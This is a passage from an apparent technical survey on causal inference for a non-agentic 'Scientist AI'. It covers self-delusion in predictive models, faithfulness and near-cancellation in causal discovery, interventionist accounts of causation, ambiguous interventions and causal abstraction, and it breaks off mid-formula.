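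Researchers working on JEPA have run into related problems. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy the usual training objective while ignoring the action, because the recorded future it has to match already contains the action's effect. It addresses this by training on targets that show what different actions would have led to. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (2026) points out that accurate predictions for the tested actions do not show that the model is right about slightly different ones.

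Still, the fixes have not required a causal graph. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects during training, so that the network must infer them from the others, and reports especially large gains on counterfactual questions. *Do-JEPA* (2026) trains on interventions without trying to recover causal variables or graphs. Both papers support LeCun's claim that a model does not need named causes, but they also suggest that predicting whatever is in the recordings is not enough.

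### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A further problem arises when a predictor starts to act and bases its next prediction on a history that includes its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that the predictor can then fall into what they call self-delusion. In their simplest example, a fair coin Θ determines which of two boxes holds a prize and which holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network learns from records of which box the expert opened (A) and what was inside, but the records leave out Θ.

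The network can correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. Now let it take the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. If it then conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

It is now certain of finding the prize, although half the time it will find the frog. The repair is to treat the choice as an intervention. This removes the expert's rule for choosing a box, so the choice no longer carries any information about Θ:

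P(prize | do(A=1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The calculation requires knowing which way the causal arrow points. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the network would be right to treat its own choice as evidence of the prize's location. The calculation also requires a variable for that location, which the records don't include.

Feedback from the world may not correct the delusion. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as one the expert made, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds double, so the probability that machine 3 is the best rises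 from 20% to 33% despite the loss. If the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss changes the odds, and the probability falls to about 8%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. The imitator that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong machine in two runs. In one of them, it pulled machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times overall. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions was mostly pulling the best machine by the end of every run.

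In a language model, the hidden variable can be any information that the human writers had and the model lacks. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so once the name is in the text, the model may treat it as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and base later text on the mistake.

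Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured a similar effect. They had language models keep a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt, and replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones. They counted a new step as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of earlier errors rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors.

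This differs somewhat from the prize-or-frog problem because the models had all the facts they needed. The errors may have been evidence about the writer, since a text full of wrong sums will probably continue with more of them. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may favour success over continuing the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may have helped. Either way, a system that began as a predictor can lose this flaw.

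There are two proposals for training the flaw away. In the one from Ortega and colleagues, the network acts, and then an expert who can see the hidden facts shows what the right action would have been. The network learns from the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the network's own action. This requires a live expert. Even unlimited recordings are not enough in general, because once the network acts differently from the expert in a recording, no other recording is guaranteed to have the same hidden facts.

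Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the network on its own actions. Half of the boxes it opens contain frogs, so it learns that its own choices are not evidence of where the prize is. They prove that repeated retraining eliminates self-delusion in a simplified setting, and support this with experiments on simple games. This effect may be one reason language models become better assistants after further training on their own outputs.

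The Scientist AI's design rules out retraining on the results of its own answers, so it has to account for their effects by treating each released prediction as an intervention. The case for explicit causal reasoning is therefore stronger for a Scientist AI than for an ordinary agent that can learn by trial and error.

Lampinen and colleagues' network learned from recordings alone and avoided the problem because its expert used no information hidden from the network. The expert used experiments to find out how the variables were connected, and the network could also see the results. Ortega and colleagues agree that self-delusion does not arise when nothing hidden influences the expert's choices. But doctors, investors and most other people whose decisions appear in text often act on things they never write down.

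### What each side would have to show

Defenders of pure prediction would need to show that a network can predict the effects of actions it has seen no experiment on, in cases where people's reasons for acting distort the correlation between action and outcome. One could test this by removing every trial of one drug from the training text, leaving in the records of patients who took it outside a trial, and asking the network what the trials found. If it gave those patients' survival rate, it would have learned the results of the trials in its training text without learning how to work out a drug's effect.

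Defenders of explicit causal models would have to show that these models do better on the same test, given the same text. Writing do() in the question does not supply the missing information, and an SCM with the wrong arrows will give a wrong answer just as a correlation would. Defenders would also have to show that the neural network answering the questions uses the causal models, since it could rely on correlations instead. If the theorems are right that any sufficiently adaptable agent must already have learned a causal model, the main advantage of an explicit one may be that people can inspect it.

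## The case that observation alone cannot establish causes

Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that anyone can infer causes from observational data, with or without an explicit causal model. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up this view in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989) as "no causes in, no causes out". She accepts that scientists can measure causes, but argues that they can reliably use probabilities to do so only if they already know a good deal about the causes at work. In the vitamin example, even a full record of who was in robust health would reveal the vitamin's effect only if we assumed there was no other confounder, which is itself a causal claim.

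In the 1980s, the philosopher Clark Glymour and his colleagues began developing computer programs that search for causal graphs, and these programs have been the sceptics' main target. Freedman and Humphreys (1999), in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?*, call it premature at best to claim that such programs rigorously infer causation from association. They argue that the theorems behind the programs imply nothing about samples of realistic size, and that the published examples look more like failures than successes.

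Dawid (2010), in *Beware of the DAG!*, has a more conceptual worry. ("DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph, the kind of graph that causal graphs usually are.) Such a graph can be just a compact record of which variables are independent of which. Researchers also read it as a set of claims about interventions, and Dawid argues that this reading needs a more explicit justification than it usually gets. His later survey, *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), recommends adding nodes that show whether someone has intervened. In the vitamin example, let F be "none" when people choose for themselves, and 1 or 0 when a health service makes everyone take the vitamin or go without. To treat the survey's figures as causal is to claim that Y is independent of F once X is known. That claim is false here:

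P(Y=1 | X=1, F=none) = 0.62

P(Y=1 | X=1, F=1) = 0.50

In survey data F is always "none", so no amount of such data could test the claim.

### When effects cancel

Most discovery programs assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. *Rabbit Hunting* (Glymour 1999) describes a real experiment over which Cartwright and Glymour argued about this assumption. In Texas and Georgia, the Transitional Aid Research Project gave monthly payments for six months to randomly chosen people who had just left prison. A year later, the police had rearrested them about as often as people who got no payments.

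The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the payments discouraged people from working and that unemployment leads to crime. Since crime had not risen, they inferred that the payments must also have reduced it directly, by just enough to offset the crime caused by unemployment. Nobody had collected data on employment. The sociologist Hans Zeisel publicly resigned from the project's committee in protest.

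We can write the leaders' theory as an SCM with invented coefficients. Let X be the size of the payment, Z unemployment and Y crime, each on an arbitrary scale, and let the noise terms be independent and normally distributed with variance 1:

X := N_X

Z := 2X + N_Z

Y := 3Z − 6X + N_Y

The path through unemployment adds 2 × 3 = 6 units of crime per unit of payment, and the direct arrow subtracts 6. Substituting for Z gives Y = 3N_Z + N_Y, so X and Y are uncorrelated although X is a direct cause of Y. Even a randomised trial of the payments would show no effect on crime, because their total effect is zero. Detecting the direct effect would require holding unemployment fixed as well.

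Now suppose a discovery program had data on all three variables. It would find that payments and crime are independent, that they become dependent given unemployment, and that the other two pairs are dependent. This is the pattern of a collider, X → Z ← Y, so a program that assumes faithfulness would report that crime causes unemployment, the reverse of the truth. More data would not expose the mistake, because a collider model can reproduce the joint distribution exactly. It needs crime to have variance 10, and unemployment to follow

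Z := 2X + 0.3Y + N′

where N′ has variance 0.1. The two models disagree about policy, however. A job scheme that lowered unemployment by one unit would lower crime by three units in the true model and have no effect on it in the collider model.

Cartwright argued that nobody could interpret the payments trial without first finding out whether unemployment causes crime. Glymour replied that the dispute is about prior probabilities. His methods in effect give exact cancellation a prior probability of zero, and on that prior the trial is good evidence that payments do not influence crime. He argued that if we took cancellation seriously everywhere, we could never conclude from a randomised trial that a treatment does nothing, because some unnoticed difference between the groups might be cancelling out its effect.

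His reply is persuasive where cancellation would be a coincidence, but some systems are built to produce it. A good thermostat turns up the heating as the weather gets colder, so the indoor temperature may show no correlation with either the heating or the weather. Bayes' rule does not solve this problem. As Glymour notes, if the data point towards exact cancellation, the posterior probability of the cancelling graph approaches zero under his kind of prior, even when that graph is the true one. The Scientist AI's prior would give every causal model some probability, so it would not rule out the true model. But the data could not change the odds between the true model and a collider model that fits equally well.

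### How much data would be enough

Exact cancellation may be rare, but near-cancellation causes similar trouble. If the direct effect of the payments is −5.9 instead of −6, the correlation between payments and crime is about 0.03. With n records, a sample correlation is typically off by about 1/√n, so it takes around 4,000 records to tell this one from zero with any confidence, and around 400,000 if the direct effect is −5.99.

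In 2003, James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman stated this problem in general terms. A method is pointwise consistent if, for every true model M,

P_M(error with n records) → 0 as n grows

It is uniformly consistent if the worst case over all models also goes to zero:

sup_M P_M(error with n records) → 0 as n grows

A discovery algorithm that is only pointwise consistent will find the right answer given enough data, but the amount needed depends on the unknown truth. Robins and his co-authors showed that many discovery algorithms are pointwise but not uniformly consistent under faithfulness, because a faithful model can be arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one. No sample size fixed in advance therefore guarantees a small chance of error. This result supports Freedman and Humphreys' complaint about realistic samples, though two of the co-authors, Scheines and Spirtes,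 were on the other side of the dispute and had helped to develop the algorithms.

How much this matters in practice depends on how common near-cancellations are, which Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. They took linear models with normal noise, like the one above, with each coefficient uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. They then calculated how often at least one correlation that should be present was no larger than a threshold λ, including correlations that remain after conditioning on other variables, since discovery algorithms test those too. A threshold of λ = 0.01 corresponds very roughly to the sampling error with 10,000 records, and λ = 0.001 to the sampling error with a million.

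In simulated graphs of ten variables, with two neighbours per variable on average, about 90% of the models had such a near-violation at λ = 0.01, and about 70% still had one at λ = 0.001. Each possible violation is a surface in the space of coefficients. A surface has no volume, but a thin layer around it does, and larger graphs have many more surfaces. Three fully connected variables have 6 surfaces and ten have 11,520, one for each combination of a pair of variables and a set of the others to condition on.

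Uhler and colleagues also proved lower bounds for particular arrangements. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, their formulas give:

| Arrangement | Formula | Share of models with a near-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 − 0.99^9 | at least 9% |
| Single ring | 1 − 0.99^46 | at least 37% |
| One cause acting on one outcome through eight intermediate variables | 1 − 0.99^1032 | over 99.9% |

These figures depend on how one samples the coefficients. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak effects, near-violations became much rarer in trees but hardly any rarer in the last arrangement, where strong effects along the many paths can still cancel each other.

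Knowing the order of the variables would help much more. If nothing is hidden and we know that payments come before unemployment and unemployment before crime, we don't need to assume faithfulness, because an ordinary regression of crime on the other two variables would recover the coefficients −6 and 3. The Scientist AI's models do not allow a cause to come later than its effect, so dated records would give it some of this advantage. A defender of Cartwright's slogan could fairly reply that the rule about time is itself a causal assumption that someone has put in.

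### Stronger and weaker versions of faithfulness

In 2003, Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes responded to the problem of near-violations by proposing a stronger assumption, called strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation that the graph does not rule out to be larger than a threshold λ. They proved that, under this assumption, the PC algorithm, a widely used method based on testing independences, is uniformly consistent for a fixed number of variables, with λ shrinking roughly in line with 1/√n, where n is the sample size. However, the calculations by Uhler and colleagues suggest that strong faithfulness is often false.

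Zhang and Spirtes have also worked with weaker assumptions, such as adjacency faithfulness, which requires only that two variables joined by an arrow are never independent, whatever else one conditions on. This is enough for a "conservative" version of the PC algorithm, which may leave the direction of an arrow undecided. For example, suppose Z is a two-letter code, X affects only its first letter, and only its second letter affects Y. In this chain, X → Z → Y, X and Y are independent both with and without conditioning on Z. The ordinary algorithm may stop after finding that they are independent without Z, and wrongly report a collider. The conservative version also tests them given Z, and leaves the directions of the arrows undecided because independence in both cases fits neither a chain nor a collider.

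This caution would not help with the payments, because those data fit a collider perfectly. Spirtes and Zhang later proposed an assumption that addresses that case, called k-triangle-faithfulness. Where three variables all have arrows between them, it requires, roughly, that the correlation between two of them be at least k times the coefficient on the arrow that joins them. Only weak effects can then go unnoticed, so a direct effect of −6 with a correlation of zero violates the assumption. The assumption allows uniformly consistent inference about some features of the graph, although the answer is sometimes "undecidable". Uhler and colleagues left open how often the assumption fails, and *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) examines this for linear models with normal noise.

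A Scientist AI can leave a causal arrow undecided, because it is supposed to report probabilities. But the inference still relies on a causal assumption about the size of effects, which cannot be fully checked against the data.

### How many experiments settle a graph

Experiments can separate effects that cancel each other out. If the project had randomised both payments and employment, payments would no longer have affected employment, and their direct effect on crime would have shown up. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) worked out how many experiments it takes to find a whole causal graph in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case*.

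Randomising a variable removes every arrow into it and leaves the arrows out of it alone. An experiment that randomises exactly one of two variables therefore shows whether that one directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither can show whether an arrow joins them, but often not which way it points. Randomising both gives no information about an arrow between them. To determine how two variables are directly connected, a researcher must randomise one without the other, and then either randomise the second without the first or observe both passively.

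If each experiment randomises at most one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to determine the causal relations among N variables when N is more than two. In the worst case, no strategy needs fewer experiments, even if the researcher chooses each one based on earlier results.

Randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments than randomising one at a time. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and not the other. All three experiments randomise variable 111, which hides any arrow into it, so a fourth only observes. That makes log2(8) + 1 = 4 experiments, including the observational one, instead of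 7. For 1,000 variables the total is 10 instead of 999 (rounding the logarithm down). If each experiment can randomise at most eight of 64 variables, 19 experiments are enough.

Few scientists can randomise hundreds of variables at once. Eberhardt and colleagues mention gene studies, in which researchers can suppress several genes together, but note that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising its activity. They also assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the sample, and that the independences in each experiment match the graph exactly. Their counts therefore still rely on faithfulness, and on unlimited data in each experiment. Experiments reduce the number of causal assumptions needed, but these results still depend on some.

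### Whether a system has to act to learn causes

The sceptics' argument leads to the objection that the Scientist AI cannot learn what causes what, because it never acts and so cannot run experiments. A rival that can explore the world would learn more, and the safer system would fall behind.

The simplest reply, which Lampinen and colleagues gave to Pearl, is that a system can learn from reports of experiments that other people have run. But the reports have to be accurate. The Scientist AI would receive each one as a communication act and would have to judge whether the trial happened as described, whereas an agent that did the randomization itself would have less to doubt.

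The system could also propose new experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without training an agent by reinforcement learning. In work from 2001 that Eberhardt and colleagues cite, Kevin Murphy, and separately Simon Tong and Daphne Koller, studied the closely related problem of choosing the single-variable intervention that would be most informative on average, given probabilities for the possible causal graphs. Suppose again that the three vitamin models are equally probable. Another survey would leave the odds unchanged, since all three predict the same frequencies. In a trial, they predict that 62%, 40% and 50% of the people given the vitamin will stay well, so a large trial would tell them apart. People could decide whether to run it and add the results to the dataset.

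This answers the claim that a system must act to learn causes. In the setting Eberhardt and colleagues studied, a fixed list of experiments is enough, and reacting to results as they arrive does not improve the worst case. But nobody chose the experiments in the scientific literature to cover every pair of variables. If no one has randomised either of two connected variables, the direction of the arrow between them may remain unknown. A system that has to wait for people to carry out its proposals will also learn more slowly than one with its own laboratory. Its proposals are also outputs that affect the world, so the guardrail would have to check them too.

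The reply is weakest where nobody can run the experiment. In the lecture *Causal Discovery by Computer*, Glymour (2015) pokes fun at the statistician R. A. Fisher's view that only experiments can reveal causes, pointing out that astronomers found the cause of the planets' motions without experimenting on the planets. But Newton could draw on experiments with falling bodies and pendulums, and he assumed that the same laws held in the sky. A guardrail judging whether an action might cause an unprecedented catastrophe would likewise have to reason from mechanisms that people have tested on a smaller scale, without a direct test of whether they still hold at the larger one.

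## What a causal claim means: the interventionist account and its critics

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposes an "interventionist" account of causal claims, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, with other variables held fixed where necessary. This is close to the definition of a causal effect in an SCM. Nobody has to carry out the intervention for the claim to be true, so the moon's gravity can cause the tides even though nobody has ever moved the moon. Some objections to the account concern only what causation ultimately is, but others would also be problems for a system that uses SCMs as its hypotheses.

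### Woodward's definitions

Earlier philosophers had tried to define causes in terms of human action. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two problems with this definition. First, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so if an experimenter checks the air pressure and freely sets the barometer's needle to match, the needle will still predict the storm without causing it. Second, a doctor may freely give patients a useless drug, and they may recover because taking a pill raises their hopes.

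Woodward's conditions rule out both cases. In the version that Dong (2022) gives in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, I is an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- I changes X and cuts it off from its other causes;
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
- I is statistically independent of anything else that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.

The experimenter's choice of needle position depends on the air pressure, which affects the storm directly. The doctor's action affects recovery through the patients' hopes as well as the drug. The conditions don't require a person to act, so a natural event can also count as an intervention.

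Woodward distinguishes total causes from direct causes. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while separate interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. In the invented equations for the prison payments, payments are a direct cause of crime but not a total cause, because the two effects on crime cancel.

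Geneticists use the same reasoning when one gene can do the job of another. Switching off the first gene may change nothing, because the second then becomes active. If they first keep the second gene inactive, they can see what the first one does.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. If the payments reduced crime by helping people pay their rent, adding a variable for unpaid rent would make the payments an indirect cause. Woodward originally defined causes in general relative to a set of variables, but later removed this restriction from his broadest definition. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) questions that change.

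### Circularity and causes that nobody can change

One objection is that the definition of an intervention already uses the idea of a cause. Woodward accepts this and says he is not trying to explain causation in non-causal terms. His account can still be informative. To find out whether a drug works, a researcher has to know that a coin toss determined who got it and that the toss did not affect recovery in some other way, but she doesn't have to know already whether the drug works. The account also conflicts with some rival theories. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, which is impossible if causes must transfer energy to their effects.

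*Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of six families of theories, concludes that none of them completely reduces causation to something else. An SCM can make predictions without such a reduction. Its arrows are assumptions, and the practical difficulty is finding out which are true.

An ideal intervention on the moon's position may be physically impossible, because any real process that moved the moon, such as the pull of another massive body, might also affect the oceans directly. Woodward replies that we can still use a well-supported theory to work out what would happen under such an intervention. In Newton's theory, tidal forces weaken with the cube of distance, so if the moon were twice as far away and nothing else changed, its tidal force would be one-eighth as strong. Woodward can answer Cartwright's complaint that interventionists mistake one way of testing causal claims for their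 meaning in the same way. He agrees that other evidence can support a causal claim, but thinks that the claim it supports is about what an intervention would do.

For some variables, it is hard to say what changing them would mean. Nobody has a clear idea of what turning a raven into a lizard would involve, so it is unclear what "being a raven causes blackness" means. Woodward's encyclopedia entry suggests replacing such a claim with one about the genes that produce the pigment. The statistician Paul Holland goes further and counts only treatments, such as drugs and diets, as causes, which excludes attributes such as race. Other researchers find this too strict.

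An SCM gives no warning in these cases. One can replace the equation for "this animal is a raven" as easily as any other, and the model will return a definite answer. A Scientist AI would need some other way to recognise interventions that make no sense.

### Mechanisms that people cannot change separately

In 1999, Daniel Hausman and Woodward defended modularity, the assumption that mechanisms can be changed separately. Cartwright argues that this assumption fails for many real systems. One of her examples is a car's carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber affects several relationships that a modeller would write as separate equations.

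Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pedal position P determines the flow of fuel, F, and of air, A:

F := gP

A := (2 − g)P

where g depends on the shape of the chamber and is normally 1. A mechanic who halves the fuel by reshaping the chamber, so that g = 0.5, will also raise the flow of air by half. But do(F = 0.5P) leaves the equation for air alone, so it predicts no change in air. That prediction would be right only if the mechanic reduced the fuel in some other way, for example by narrowing the fuel line.

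We can repair the model by making the shape of the chamber a variable with arrows to both flows. Reshaping the chamber and narrowing the fuel line are then different interventions with different results. But someone has to notice the shared part first. This objection applies to the Scientist AI's predictions about actions. If a law that fixes wages also changes how employers decide whom to hire, a model that replaces only the wage equation will mispredict the law's effects.

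### Whether physics contains causes

In *On the Notion of Cause* (1912–13), Bertrand Russell argued that advanced sciences do without causes. Newton's equations, for example, relate the state of a whole system at one time to its state at any other. We can use them to calculate the past from the future as well as the future from the past, so they do not single out the earlier state as the cause.

John Norton's *Causation as Folk Science* (2003) adds a case in which something happens without a cause. A ball rests at the top of a dome whose shape makes the ball's acceleration equal to √r, where r is its distance from the top in suitable units. The ball can stay at r = 0 for ever. But for any time T, it can also stay there until T and then move according to

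r = (t − T)^4 / 144

This satisfies the law, because the acceleration is then (t − T)²/12, which equals √r. Newton's laws therefore allow the ball to start rolling at any moment and give no probabilities for when it will. Norton still thinks causal language is useful in limited areas, much as physicists still use Newton's gravitational force although general relativity has no such force.

Pearl accepts part of this. He has written that causality disappears if a model includes the whole universe, because nothing is left outside to intervene. Philosophers disagree about smaller systems. Mathias Frisch argues that classical electromagnetism uses causes extensively. Measurements on entangled particles are a harder case. The results are correlated even when the particles are far apart, but nobody can use one particle to control the other, so most physicists conclude that neither result causes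 the other.

An SCM meant to cover every statement about the world would have to handle such cases. But the objection hardly weakens causal models of medicine or banking, where something outside the system can change one part of it.

### Whether higher-level things can be causes

A person's belief may cause them to take a vitamin, but their brain state also causes the action. The belief supervenes on the brain state, meaning that it cannot change unless the brain state does. Woodward's original conditions require an intervention on the belief to leave other causes of the action unchanged, unless they lie on the path from the belief to the action. The intervention would therefore have to change the belief without changing the brain state, which is impossible. This seems to imply that beliefs cause nothing, and a similar argument would apply to temperatures and prices.

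The philosopher Michael Baumgartner developed this argument against the many writers who had hoped that interventionism would show how higher-level properties can be causes. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the argument is wrong to hold a belief's physical basis fixed while the belief changes. Researchers control for a confounder because it could vary separately from the cause, but a belief cannot change unless its physical basis does. His amended definition lets an intervention on the belief change its basis too. Critics respond that no experiment could then show whether the belief had any effect beyond those of its physical basis.

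In practice, scientists intervene on higher-level variables. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, describes how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a device to hold the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a chosen level, and measured how the channels within the membrane responded. The voltage is a property of the whole membrane, but it affects the channels, which are parts of the membrane.

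Woodward (2015) presents his account as a contribution to scientific method instead of a theory of what causation is. A designer of a Scientist AI can take the same attitude to the disputes about circularity and higher-level causes, since neither changes what a model predicts. But the amended definition leaves a practical problem, because if changing a higher-level variable also changes its basis, the result may depend on how the basis changes.

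### When one intervention is really several

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with total cholesterol. LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. In their invented population, 40% of people have high LDL and 20% have high HDL, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of the two is high:

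| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

About 48% of the population has heart disease. Suppose doctors want to bring everyone's total cholesterol to a medium level. A drug that did this by producing high HDL and low LDL would reduce the rate of heart disease to 10%, while one that produced low HDL and high LDL would raise it to 80%. A randomised trial would correctly measure the effect of the drug it used, but it would not reveal that reaching the same total another way has a different effect.

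An SCM can predict the wrong rate of heart disease for both drugs in two ways. In the survey data, 61% of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease, so a model with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease predicts a rate of 61% under do(total = medium). A model that includes HDL and LDL, and treats the total as one of their effects, predicts 48%. In that model, the intervention replaces only the equation for the total, and the total has no effect on anything, as with mass in kilograms and pounds.

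Adding a hidden confounder to the simpler model cannot solve the problem. In the survey, 26.8% of the population has both medium total cholesterol and heart disease. Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing in an SCM, so these people must still have heart disease after do(total = medium). The model must therefore predict a heart disease rate of at least 26.8%, but the better drug reduces the actual rate to 10%. If giving that drug is treated as do(total = medium), no SCM can match both the survey and the drug's effect. Averaging over many SCMs would not help, because all of them would represent the drug by the same wrong intervention.

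In another version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 10% when the total is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high. Both drugs then lead to a rate of 30%, so the intervention is unambiguous for heart disease. It is still ambiguous for another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL. As Dong emphasises, whether a variable is suitable depends on which of its effects we want to know.

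The ambiguity also affects causal discovery. Suppose that researchers in the first version of the example record four variables: total cholesterol, heart disease, the disease that HDL causes and another disease that LDL causes. There are 12 questions of the form "does changing this variable affect that one?" If the researchers assume that every intervention is unambiguous, existing algorithms can answer six of them, and all six answers are "no effect". Without that assumption, the algorithms can answer only two. One of the answers they can no longer give is that total cholesterol has no effect on the disease that HDL causes. That answer would be wrong if someone changed total cholesterol by changing HDL.

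The faithfulness assumption causes a further difficulty. If heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, HDL and LDL give no further information about it once the total is known. That independence holds because HDL and LDL carry equal risks, not because of the graph, so ordinary faithfulness rules out the case in which total cholesterol is a good variable. Spirtes and Scheines therefore modify the assumption. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that ill-defined variables can mislead standard discovery methods, and suggests detecting them by separating the data into statistically independent components.

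### Sentences as variables

Each variable in the Scientist AI's formal design corresponds to a statement, and many statements are logically connected. Woodward proposes a test for whether variables are distinct enough to cause one another. It must be possible to set each one to any of its values, whatever the values of the others, ignoring limits that come only from causal laws. "She said hello" and "she said hello loudly" fail this test because the second cannot be true if the first is false.

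Suppose a model has a variable for whether it rained in Montreal on a certain day, which depends on two others, for rain in the morning and rain in the afternoon. If it rained in the morning, setting "it rained that day" to false gives a contradictory result, a dry day with a wet morning. The designers could avoid this by defining the day's variable in terms of the other two and intervening on those instead. Making the day dry then means making both the morning and the afternoon dry. But rain in the morning, in the afternoon or in both would make "it rained that day" true, and these may have different effects on an afternoon football match.

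Spirtes and Scheines suggest giving the full range of possible results, answering "can't tell", or assigning probabilities to the different ways of carrying out the intervention. Probabilities suit a Bayesian system, but they have to reflect what the person carrying out the intervention is likely to do. If a guardrail evaluates a plan to "bring total cholesterol to medium" and assigns equal probability to the two drugs, it will predict a 45% rate of heart disease. That looks slightly better than doing nothing, although one of the drugs would raise the rate to 80%. The guardrail would do better to find out which drug and dose the doctors intend to use.

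### When a coarse model matches a detailed one

A causal explanation can sometimes leave out detail. Describing the position and motion of each molecule in a gas takes six numbers, but once we know the temperature and volume, these molecular details make almost no difference to the pressure. Some interventionists have argued that coarse explanations can be better than detailed ones because they cite causes that are "just enough" for their effects. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) challenges this argument. In his chapter on levels, Woodward claims only that coarse variables are acceptable when the missing details would make no difference to the outcome.

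Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern turned a similar idea into formal definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). A function τ (tau) takes each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. An intervention in the detailed model has a coarse counterpart if the states it allows correspond exactly to those that some coarse intervention allows. For example, setting HDL high and LDL low corresponds to setting the total to medium. Setting only HDL high has no counterpart, because the total could still be medium or high. Leaving aside some technical conditions, the coarse model is a τ-abstraction if, for every allowed intervention x with coarse counterpart ω(x),

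τ(detailed result after do(x)) = coarse result after do(ω(x))

In other words, intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. Total cholesterol passes this test for heart disease when the risk depends only on the total. It fails in the original example because the two drugs correspond to the same intervention on total cholesterol but have different effects on heart disease.

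In a strong abstraction, the allowed interventions must include every possible intervention on the coarse model. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable must also summarise a separate group of detailed variables. Ordinary descriptions often break this rule. For example, "it rained that day" and "it rained that morning" both depend on the morning's weather. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

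The choice of definition matters. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a coarse model that satisfies an earlier, weaker definition but lacks a causal relationship found in the original model. The weaker definition also requires less agreement between the models when it allows few interventions. A coarse model that matches the few experiments people have run may therefore mispredict the next one.

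Researchers can also use abstraction to check whether a neural network uses a causal model that people can read. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) treats the network's internal activity as the detailed model. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it first adds the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, it answers 6, and given 4, 5 and 6, it answers 15. We can find the activity that seems to represent the first sum and copy it from the second run into the first. If our theory is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. A similar test could show whether the network that answers a Scientist AI's questions relies on the causes it lists, if researchers can find where it represents them.

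## Assigning probabilities to competing causal graphs

Once someone has chosen the variables, a Bayesian system has to divide its belief among the causal graphs that might connect them. For a graph G and a dataset D, Bayes' rule gives

P(G | D) = P(D | G) P(G) / Σ_G′ P(D | G′) P(G′)

where P(G) is the prior and the sum runs over every possible graph. A graph leaves the strength of each effect open, so its likelihood is an average over all settings θ of the parameters in its mechanisms:

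P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) dθ

The sum over graphs soon becomes impossible to compute directly. If a(n) is the number of causal graphs on n variables, with a(0) = 1, then

a(n) = Σ_k (−1)^(k+1) C(n, k) 2^(k(n−k)) a(n−k), for k from 1 to n

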